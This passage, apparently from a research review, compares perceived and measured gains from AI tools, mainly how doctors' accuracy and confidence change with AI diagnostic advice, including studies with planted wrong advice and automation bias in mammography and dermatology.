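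The company with the target would have been a good place for such a study. Its records cover 28 months and show when each developer began using AI. If the company had asked its developers every few months how much AI had increased their number of pull requests, researchers could have compared each answer with an estimate of the actual increase. Since nobody assigned the tools at random, they would still have had to use other people's work to estimate how many pull requests each developer would have made without AI.

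### Perceived and objective results in the wider literature

The systematic review by Wittig and colleagues covers 45 papers and reports. Its comparison of the two kinds of evidence uses only the 27 that explicitly examined productivity. The reviewers took 167 results from these and classified each as positive, negative, neutral or mixed.

| Type of result | Number | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed |
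|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 90 | 71.1% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Objective | 77 | 54.5% | 29.9% | 14.3% | 1.3% |

Perceived results were positive more often than objective results, by 16.6 percentage points. Over half of the objective results were also positive, so this literature does not support the view that developers only imagine the gains. The difference compares how often studies reported a benefit, not how large the benefit was, so it does not measure the gap between perceived and actual gains. A study in which people believed they saved 50% of their time and one in which they actually saved 5% would both count as positive.

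Wittig and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. The type of result was significantly associated with its direction (p < 0.05), but the test treated all results as independent, although many came from the same papers. How a study reported its findings made a larger difference. Results were positive 81.5% of the time when researchers only described a tendency, compared with 53.9% when they tested it statistically. Perceived results may therefore look better partly because researchers tested them less strictly.

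The design of a questionnaire can also produce positive answers. Many questionnaires ask people whether they agree that an AI tool improves their productivity. The reviewers point out that this scale cannot distinguish people who think the tool makes no difference from those who think it slows them down, since both would disagree. The BNY Mellon questionnaire had the same limitation. Its lowest option was "No time savings", so engineers could not report that Copilot slowed them down.

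## Doctors' accuracy and confidence when AI helps them diagnose

Doctors often become more confident in their diagnoses when AI helps them, but they do not always become more accurate. In some experiments confidence and accuracy rose together, but in another confidence rose while accuracy barely improved. In a trial with rare diseases, doctors with AI diagnosed far more cases correctly but were also much more confident in their wrong diagnoses. Doctors also failed to follow a lot of correct advice, so AI helped them less than it could have.

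If a doctor's accuracy and average confidence rise by the same amount with AI, the extra confidence is warranted on average, but she may have become more accurate on some cases and more confident on others. Researchers can detect this only by comparing accuracy and confidence case by case, which only some of the experiments did.

### Written cases and GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a chatbot improves doctors' reasoning. In late 2023, 50 physicians in the United States had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the physicians could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders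 scored the whole answer without knowing whether the physician had access to GPT-4.

The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. When Goh and colleagues themselves gave the cases to GPT-4, its median score was 92%. They did not measure confidence, so we can't tell from this trial whether the physicians believed GPT-4 had helped them.

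The trial does not establish whether the physicians saw better answers than their own and rejected them. The researchers had carefully refined their own prompt, while the physicians wrote theirs and may have received worse answers. Fourteen of the 50 physicians had used a language model at most once before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations, which include poor prompting, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions.

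Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to remove the prompting problem. They gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 with ready-made instructions, so the physicians only had to paste in the case. In one group, GPT-4 analysed the case first. In the other, physicians answered alone and then pasted in their answers for a second opinion. GPT-4 could then set out where the two analyses agreed and differed. The cases and scoring were the same as in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

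Physicians averaged 85% when GPT-4 went first and 82% when it gave a second opinion. The comparison figure was 75%, the average for the answers that the second-opinion group gave before consulting GPT-4. Part of that group's gain may have come from reconsidering the case, since nobody reconsidered without AI. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the physicians who used it. (The 90% in the paper's abstract appears to be the median.)

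At the end of the session, 96% of the AI-first group and 97% of the second-opinion group agreed that seeing GPT-4's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Their scores had also risen on average, so the added confidence was warranted overall. But Everett and colleagues asked only once, so their data don't show in which cases the physicians felt surer. In the second-opinion group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Any added confidence in the 12 cases that got worse would have been misplaced.

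Doctors could be justified in feeling more confident even where their scores did not change, because agreement from an accurate, independent adviser is good reason to be surer of a diagnosis. However, GPT-4's second opinions were not fully independent. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases in which GPT-4 had already received the physician's three diagnoses and 29 in which it had not. GPT-4's list included all three diagnoses in 48% of the first group, despite instructions to disregard them, and in 3% of the second. Physicians who took GPT-4's agreement as confirmation were therefore relying partly on their own earlier opinion.

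### More correct diagnoses and more confident errors

In their rare-disease trial, Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR, a language model they had trained to suggest rare diseases from a patient's written record. They randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to use either the internet alone or the internet and RaDaR, and 76 finished. Each physician first diagnosed five cases from their own specialty unaided, then reassessed them with the assigned help. After each case, the physicians rated their confidence and the usefulness of the help from 1 to 5.

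| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 40 | 36 |
| Correct diagnoses, unaided | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct diagnoses, with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Average helpfulness rating | 3.36 | 4.19 |
| Wrong diagnoses with confidence of 4 or 5 | 27.1% | 65.9% |
| Average confidence error | 0.39 | 0.48 |

RaDaR improved physicians' accuracy by 21 percentage points over the internet alone (95% confidence interval 11 to 32), so some extra confidence was warranted. Physicians took about the same time in both groups. Confidence in correct diagnoses was similarly high in both groups, but physicians with RaDaR were confident in about two thirds of their wrong diagnoses, compared with about a quarter for those using the internet alone. Their confidence was therefore a poorer guide to whether a diagnosis was right.

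With RaDaR, a smaller share of diagnoses were wrong, but a larger share were both wrong and confident. The percentages imply that 144 of the internet group's 200 diagnoses were wrong (72%) and 39 were both wrong and confident (20%). For the RaDaR group, they imply that 91 of 180 diagnoses were wrong (51%) and 60 were both wrong and confident (33%). Confident errors may be more dangerous, because an unsure doctor is more likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

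The rise in the average confidence error, from 0.39 to 0.48, is much weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues calculated this score as a mean absolute error, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Perfectly calibrated physicians who were equally likely to be right in every case would have scored 2 × 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.40 in the internet group and 2 × 0.494 × 0.506 = 0.50 in the RaDaR group, about the same increase as the actual one. The higher score alone is therefore no reason to think that RaDaR made anyone's calibration worse.

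The comparison of wrong diagnoses does not have this defect, but it was exploratory, and the researchers reported it without a statistical test. Each physician contributed up to five diagnoses, so a few very confident physicians could have influenced the percentages. Still, the difference between 27% and 66% is large. A possible reason is that physicians who searched the internet often knew they had found no convincing candidate, while RaDaR always gave physicians plausible diseases to choose from.

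### Mammograms and eardrums

Radiology residents in Romania became more confident with AI, although their classifications hardly improved. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents assessed mammograms of 223 breasts. They classified each breast on the BI-RADS scale, which here ran from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (very likely cancer), and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they saw the images again, along with their earlier answers and the output of an AI program that marked suspicious areas. They could then revise their classifications and confidence ratings.

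The residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of the 2,230 readings and their classification in 9.7%. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57, and the share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 increased from 70.0% to 81.3%. Exact agreement with two expert radiologists increased only from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 216 changed classifications, 131 moved closer to the experts' and 80 moved further away.

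The reasons residents gave also suggest that much of the new confidence came from trusting the program. In 325 readings, they changed their confidence but not their classification. They attributed 83% of these changes to trusting the program over their initial judgement, and only 6% to the program marking a finding they had missed.

Some of this confidence seems warranted. The residents improved at BI-RADS 4, the level at which doctors consider a biopsy. Among the breasts that the experts placed at 4 or 5, the share that the residents classified the same way rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, and false alarms did not become more common. Cîrlig and colleagues had no group that read the images a second time without AI, so the residents may have become surer partly because they had seen the mammograms before. The researchers did not report whether confidence rose more in readings that agreed with the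 experts, and they compared the residents' readings with expert opinion rather than biopsy results.

In a Swedish experiment, confidence followed accuracy more closely. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary care physicians and medical students. Participants diagnosed each eardrum as normal, acutely infected, or having fluid behind it without acute infection, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They then saw the photographs again in a new order, with a probability for each diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made up these probabilities, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three, and did not tell participants this beforehand.

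Overall, accuracy rose from 64% to 75% and average confidence from 3.9 to 4.2. The table separates the photographs by whether the supposed AI was right.

| Supposed AI | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Confidence without it | Confidence with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (18 photographs) | 67% | 83% | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Wrong (3 photographs) | 41% | 25% | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Participants became more confident on the photographs where they also became more accurate, so the increase was warranted. On the other three, their accuracy fell by 16 percentage points but their confidence stayed the same. They had been less confident about those three from the start, so they had some idea which ones were difficult, but they did not notice that the advice had made their answers worse.

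Hedman and colleagues reported confidence by whether the advice was right, not by whether the participant was right, so this is only a partial comparison. It also depends on only three photographs with wrong advice. As in the mammography study, no participants examined the images a second time without AI.

Differences in confidence between participants were not a reliable guide to skill either. In the first round, women rated their confidence lower than men did (3.8 compared with 4.1), although they were not significantly less accurate. With the supposed AI, women were more accurate than men (77% compared with 73%).

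### Correct advice that doctors did not follow

Doctors can lose accuracy by trusting AI too little as well as too much. Hedman and colleagues counted how often participants changed their answers when they and the supposed AI had initially disagreed about the right diagnosis:

| First answer | Supposed AI | Final answer | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 784 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 746 |
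| Right | Wrong | Right | 148 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 174 |

Relative AI reliance was 51% (784 of 1,530), so participants failed to benefit from about half of the advice that could have corrected them. Relative self-reliance was 46% (148 of 322), so they also gave up more than half of their right answers when the advice was wrong. They missed over four times as many correct answers by rejecting good advice as they lost by accepting bad advice (746 compared with 174), because the two error rates were similar but good advice was far more common. With an accurate AI, under-reliance can therefore reduce accuracy more than over-reliance does, even if doctors are equally prone to both.

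The counts do not quite match the study's other results. They give a final accuracy of 70% across all 5,439 answers, while the researchers report 75%. The difference comes from the photographs on which the supposed AI was right, where the counts give 78% and the researchers report 83%. If the roughly 240 missing correct answers all belonged in the first row, the relative AI reliance would be 67%, close to the 64.3% among the physicians Chanda and colleagues studied. Participants would still have left about 500 errors uncorrected.

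Participants also changed some answers for reasons unrelated to the advice. In 284 cases, they switched to a wrong diagnosis even though their first answer and the supposed AI's advice were both right. They had to diagnose each photograph from scratch in the second round, so some of these changes were probably just inconsistency.

A larger experiment gives better evidence on how radiologists weigh an AI's opinion. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's probabilities for various diseases, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. They also answered in probabilities, so each answer gave both a diagnosis and their confidence in it. The researchers could compare every answer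 with a standard based on the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve it. The radiologists moved their probabilities towards the AI's predictions but gave those predictions too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

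The average also combines gains in some cases with losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when a radiologist was unsure and did harm when the radiologist was confident. They improved accuracy when the AI gave a clear answer and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the losses, because a person who underweights good advice still gains something from it. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had examined.

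A made-up example shows how this can lead to a mistake. A disease affects 20% of patients, or odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on an X-ray and raises her estimate to 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The shadow has multiplied the odds by (2/3) ÷ (1/4), or about 2.67. The AI also estimates 40%, because of the same shadow. If she raised her estimate again, she would be counting the shadow twice, so she should stay at 40%.

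If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by 2.67 again and arrives at 64%. If she is more sceptical and gives the estimate half the weight of independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by the square root of 2.67 and arrives at 52%. Even with this discount, she is 12 percentage points too confident and has moved from "probably absent" to "probably present".

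A radiologist can therefore give an AI too little weight in general and still be too reassured when it agrees with them. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked. Someone who believes an AI is less accurate than it is will give it too little weight even if their logic is perfect. The researchers calculate that, given how the radiologists behaved, most cases are best left to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI.

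The mammography residents seem to have relied on AI most when they were unsure. They changed 27.0% of the classifications they had initially made with a confidence of 2, but only 3.6% of those made with a confidence of 5. Relying on AI in this way would be sensible if their confidence reflected their accuracy, and it fits the finding that AI helps unsure radiologists more. But a resident who was confident and wrong would rarely accept a correction.

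Everett and colleagues found another possible sign of under-reliance. Physicians who saw GPT-4's analysis before giving their own answer scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it afterward. The latter group may have held on to their first impressions. But GPT-4's advice to them also tended to repeat their own diagnoses, so it may simply have been less useful.

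### Which doctors benefit

The effect of AI varies from doctor to doctor, and a doctor's experience is a poor predictor of it. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed chest X-ray readings by 140 radiologists with and without AI. Several of the researchers also worked on the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, and the designs are so similar that the two papers probably share data and should not count as independent evidence.

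Yu and colleagues measured how far each radiologist's stated probability was from the reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, the average error ranged from about 6 points for the best radiologist to 14 for the worst. With AI, the change in error ranged from 1.4 points better to 1.3 points worse. On the single question of whether the X-ray was abnormal, the range was much wider, from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse.

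Some of this variation is chance. After correcting for it, Yu and colleagues found that the half of the radiologists who benefited more improved by an average of 0.47 points, while the other half got worse by 0.36. They then tried to predict who would benefit more from years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools. The radiologists predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points and the rest by 0.09, so these characteristics did not predict who would benefit more.

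Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between radiologists' skill and how much they improved with AI when they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. Weaker radiologists appear to gain more if researchers use the same cases to measure both, but that result is misleading. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of cases will probably do better on them the next time, with or without AI, and will then look like a weak reader who benefited.

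The results of the trials with language models are consistent with this, but the trials were too small to detect modest differences. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in RaDaR's benefit between more and less experienced physicians. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, years of experience did not significantly affect scores. Goh and colleagues found similar results for residents and fully trained physicians.

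Experience does not seem to have protected physicians from bad advice in the study by Hedman and colleagues, although they conclude that the most experienced physicians benefited from the supposed AI without being misled by it. This group was the most accurate, improving from 69% to 80% overall. But on the three photographs with wrong advice, its accuracy fell from 56% to 36%, about the same drop as the students', from 35% to 17%. The experienced physicians ended up ahead because they started out more accurate. With only 34 people in this group, a small difference in either direction would have been hard to detect.

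Doctors therefore can't safely infer from their seniority or past use of such tools that AI will improve their diagnoses. Even good doctors may benefit from AI, since the most accurate group of Swedish physicians gained 11 percentage points.

### Doctors' estimates of their own improvement

The experiments in this section recorded confidence, probabilities, helpfulness or reasons for changing an answer. They did not ask doctors how many more cases they had diagnosed correctly because of AI, which would be the medical equivalent of METR's question to developers about time saved. Their published results therefore cannot show whether doctors overestimate AI's effect on their accuracy, or by how many percentage points.

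The helpfulness ratings in the rare-disease trial come closest to a comparison of perceived and actual improvement. Physicians with RaDaR improved by 36 percentage points over their unaided answers and rated its helpfulness 4.19. Those with only the internet improved by 16.5 points and rated its helpfulness 3.36. The group that improved more gave the higher rating, so the physicians were not simply mistaken about whether the tools helped. But a physician who gave RaDaR a 4 might have believed it added 10 points to their accuracy, or 50. Each physician also rated only one kind of help, so nobody compared the two directly.

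Every physician diagnosed the same five cases unaided and then with help, so Chen and colleagues could have asked them at the end how many of their first answers they thought were right, and how many of their final ones. The difference would have been each physician's own estimate of their improvement. The RaDaR group actually improved by about 1.8 cases out of five. The internet group improved by about 0.8 without RaDaR, so a physician who credited RaDaR with the whole improvement would have overestimated its contribution by around 15 percentage points.

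## How doctors respond when the AI is wrong

Doctors can become more accurate on average with AI and still give up some right answers because of it. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's advice and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. That is a net gain of 87 right answers over 736 decisions, or 11.8 percentage points. The average would have risen just as much if they had corrected 87 answers and lost none, but a patient whose doctor abandons the right diagnosis is worse off than without AI.

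In experiments, wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of beginners, specialists with over ten years of experience and physicians trained to evaluate AI critically. It is less clear whether these doctors noticed that the AI had misled them, because few of the experiments recorded their confidence.

### Why researchers plant errors

An accurate AI seldom gives bad advice, so researchers who wait for its mistakes collect few of them. Physicians in Chanda's study each answered 16 questions and saw an average of two wrong answers from the AI. The physician's first answer was right, and so could be changed to a wrong one, in only about one of those two cases. Researchers can collect far more such cases by deliberately showing physicians wrong advice, either by altering what an AI said or by making it up.

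Planting errors also lets researchers separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the case, because they can give right advice to some doctors and wrong advice to others on the same case. An AI's own mistakes tend to fall on hard cases, which doctors would often have got wrong anyway. Physicians in Chanda's study, working alone, were right on 73% of the questions the AI got right but only 52% of those it got wrong.

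### Trained physicians in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 participants had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional reference sources.

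The researchers randomly gave 22 physicians the unaltered recommendations and the other 22 a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
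| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the reasoning score is 8.3 to 19.7 points, and for the first-choice diagnosis it is 10.0 to 26.6 points. The unadjusted differences are slightly smaller, at 11.6 and 14.4 points.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the cases that had them. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The errors could not mislead those who ignored the recommendations, so the effect on those who read them was presumably larger.

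Scores also varied more in the group with errors, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7. This would be expected if the errors made some answers worse and didn't affect others. However, physicians who spotted an error may also have stopped trusting the correct recommendations, and the overall averages can't show how much of the harm came from this and how much came from following wrong recommendations.

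Both groups received AI advice, so the trial shows that physicians do worse with partly wrong advice than with correct advice, but not whether they do worse than they would without AI. It also can't show how often physicians had the right diagnosis in mind before reading a wrong one. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training helped, only that it did not fully protect them. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard with 72 trained physicians.

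### A dermatology assistant's own mistakes

Chanda and colleagues' assistant, CORA, used the language model Llama-4 Scout to answer the questions, and the researchers did not plant any of its errors. The invitation to the study did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong. The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after residency. With CORA, 37 became more accurate, eight stayed the same and one became less accurate.

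The published counts make it possible to calculate the physicians' accuracy separately for CORA's right and wrong answers.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| Total | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

When CORA was wrong, the physicians' accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. The drop had little effect on their average accuracy because CORA was wrong in only one in eight decisions.

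When CORA was right and the physician was initially wrong, the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 decisions (64.3%, called relative AI reliance). When the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 decisions (64.6%, called relative self-reliance). In another 44 decisions, both were wrong at first, and no physician found the right answer on a second look.

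Chanda and colleagues describe this as discriminating reliance rather than blind deference, which would have brought relative self-reliance close to zero. But despite their long experience, the physicians gave up a right answer in about one in three cases where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one.

In only six of 473 decisions, physicians gave up a right answer even though CORA's output agreed with it. Chanda and colleagues do not discuss these reversals. The physicians may have misread a cited passage, doubted themselves or clicked the wrong option.

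### Citations that seemed to support a wrong answer

Before giving a final answer, the physicians in the Chanda study rated whether each passage CORA cited contained enough information to support CORA's answer. They were told to judge this separately from whether they thought the answer was correct. Their ratings closely matched what they did next.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
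|---|---|---|
| Replaced their wrong answer with CORA's right one | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost never gave up a right answer for a wrong one from CORA unless they judged that a citation supported CORA's answer. When they judged a citation supportive, they gave up their right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can cover the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question. A physician who finds such a passage may feel that they have checked the answer when they have only confirmed that the passage is on the right topic.

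Physicians had good reason to take the citations into account. In the decisions where either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) with a supportive citation and in 50 of 75 (67%) without one. By being suspicious of CORA's unsupported answers, physicians lost more right answers than they saved. They kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where it was right, but rejected CORA's answer in 33 of the 50 cases where CORA was right.

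This does not prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. The researchers did not randomly assign supportive citations to answers, and they did not include a condition without citations. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already suspected that CORA was right may have been more willing to accept a passage as support, despite the instructions.

The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for keeping a right answer is 17.2% to 52.6% with a supportive citation and 79.2% to 100% without one. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The researchers also highlighted relevant sentences and hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, so the presentation differed from ordinary use.

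### Explanations as a safeguard

AI developers often provide explanations, such as citations, hoping that users will notice when an answer is wrong. In an earlier study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians with deliberately biased models and found that explanations did not protect them from the models' errors.

Later experiments with medical images have not shown that explanations solve the problem. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the scan that had influenced its prediction, accuracy was 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant increase over the prediction alone.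 These are averages over all the scans, so they don't show whether the highlighting helped when the prediction was wrong.

Chanda and colleagues cite two experiments that give more direct evidence. In one, radiologists reading chest X-rays deferred to the AI's diagnoses faster when shown highlighted images, whether the diagnoses were right or wrong. In the other, people without medical expertise trusted an AI's answers more when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. Explanations can apparently make advice more persuasive without making it easier to check.

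### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

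| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups were about equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did better than the others but still misclassified more than half of the mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch called the effect on highly experienced radiologists surprising.

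The differences in the table overstate how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the researchers did not compare these readings with readings made without AI. The radiologists would have misclassified some of the 12 mammograms even without AI, and correct suggestions probably improved their accuracy on the others. In Cîrlig and colleagues' study, Romanian residents agreed with experts on only 46.6% of mammograms before seeing any AI output.

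If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right on half of the mammograms without suggestions, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points, not 60, and right suggestions raised it by about 30. Because 70% of the supposed AI's last 40 suggestions were right, the radiologists' average accuracy would have risen by about 12 points (0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 30), even though they followed most of the wrong suggestions.

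In a later experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined the same 60 cases twice, first alone and then six weeks later with a commercial AI program. The program's errors were real, but the researchers chose the cases to include 14 cancers it missed and 14 false alarms it raised.

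On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. On the false alarms, their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly classified as normal, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case in which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on their own. Only two did so with the AI, although the program had marked three areas.

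The researchers suggest that readers can dismiss the AI's false alarms more easily than they can find cancers it missed. A false alarm directs the reader to an area to examine, but nothing draws attention to a cancer the AI missed. Alternatively, the readers may have become less inclined to report anything suspicious the second time, which would also lower sensitivity and raise specificity. No group reread the cases without AI, so the study can't rule out this explanation.

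Eye tracking partly supports the idea that readers searched less thoroughly. On the cancers that the program missed, their gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. This difference may be too small to explain a fall of 32 percentage points in sensitivity. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and that their accuracy improved. The same habit would be harmful if the program failed to mark a cancer, because the cancer would be in the part that received less attention.

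### Planted errors and real error rates

Planted errors are usually much more frequent than real ones. The table shows how often the advice was wrong in five experiments and what the researchers could compare it with.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Origin of the errors | Comparison with work without AI | Confidence reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan trial, group with errors | 3 of 6 cases | Planted | No | No |
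| Chanda and colleagues | 92 of 736 decisions | The AI's own | Yes | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 50 mammograms | Planted | No | Yes |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 cases | The AI's own, selected | Yes | No |
| Hedman and colleagues | 3 of 21 photographs | Planted | Yes | Yes |

The frequency of errors matters because it partly determines whether AI helps on average. If *e* is the share of wrong advice, then

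change in accuracy = (1 − *e*) × gain when the AI is right − *e* × loss when it is wrong

Chanda's physicians gained 16.1 percentage points in accuracy when CORA was right and lost 18.5 when it was wrong. CORA was wrong 12.5% of the time, so their overall accuracy rose by 0.875 × 16.1 − 0.125 × 18.5, or 11.8 points. If CORA had been wrong half the time and the physicians had reacted in the same way, their accuracy would have fallen by about one point. An experiment with many planted errors can therefore make a useful tool look harmful, even if it measures the reaction to each error correctly.

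Doctors may react differently at different error rates. A doctor who sees an error in every other case may become suspicious and check more carefully, while one whose AI has been right a hundred times in a row may stop checking and accept the next mistake. Experiments that plant frequent errors could therefore overstate the total harm but understate how likely doctors are to accept any one mistake. The measured harm also depends on how convincing the researchers make the errors, since obvious mistakes would do less harm than subtle ones.

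Doctors also accept mistakes that researchers did not plant. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of patients' electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Experiments with planted errors also can't show whether an AI does more good than harm in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 participants in breast screening to AI-supported or standard reading. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 people, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. Some readers may still have missed cancers because of the AI, but the extra cancers found outnumbered these. The review concludes that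 the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

### Wrong answers and misplaced confidence

A doctor who follows wrong advice from an AI makes a diagnostic error, but she has not necessarily misjudged herself. She may know she is unsure and defer to a program that is usually right. To detect a misjudgement, a study would have to record her confidence or how much she thought the AI had influenced her.

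Both outcomes in the Pakistan trial measured diagnostic accuracy. Chanda and colleagues recorded what physicians thought of the citations, and Taib and colleagues recorded where readers looked. None of these results can show whether the doctors were overconfident.

Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists about their confidence. According to Diagnostic Imaging, inexperienced radiologists rated their own BI-RADS assessments at a median of 2 out of 10 and the accuracy of the supposed AI at 9. The supposed AI had been right on 38 of the 50 mammograms (76%). These radiologists seem to have overestimated the tool rather than their own skill, though the size of the error is unclear because a rating of 9 out of 10 isn't the same as a claim of 90% accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that low confidence may have made these radiologists more vulnerable to wrong suggestions.

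The Swedish experiment by Hedman and colleagues comes closer to showing a misjudgement, because wrong advice lowered participants' accuracy on some photographs but their average confidence on those photographs stayed the same. However, this average combines participants who followed the advice with those who resisted it.

Confidence ratings also don't show whether doctors know how far an AI has swayed them. Chanda and colleagues could have tested this by asking each physician how many right answers they had given up after seeing CORA's advice, then comparing the replies with the record. The average was 0.5 per physician, or 0.37 counting only changes that followed wrong advice. The physicians couldn't easily work this out, because nobody told them during the study which of CORA's answers were wrong.

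## Doctors' impressions compared with records of clinical work

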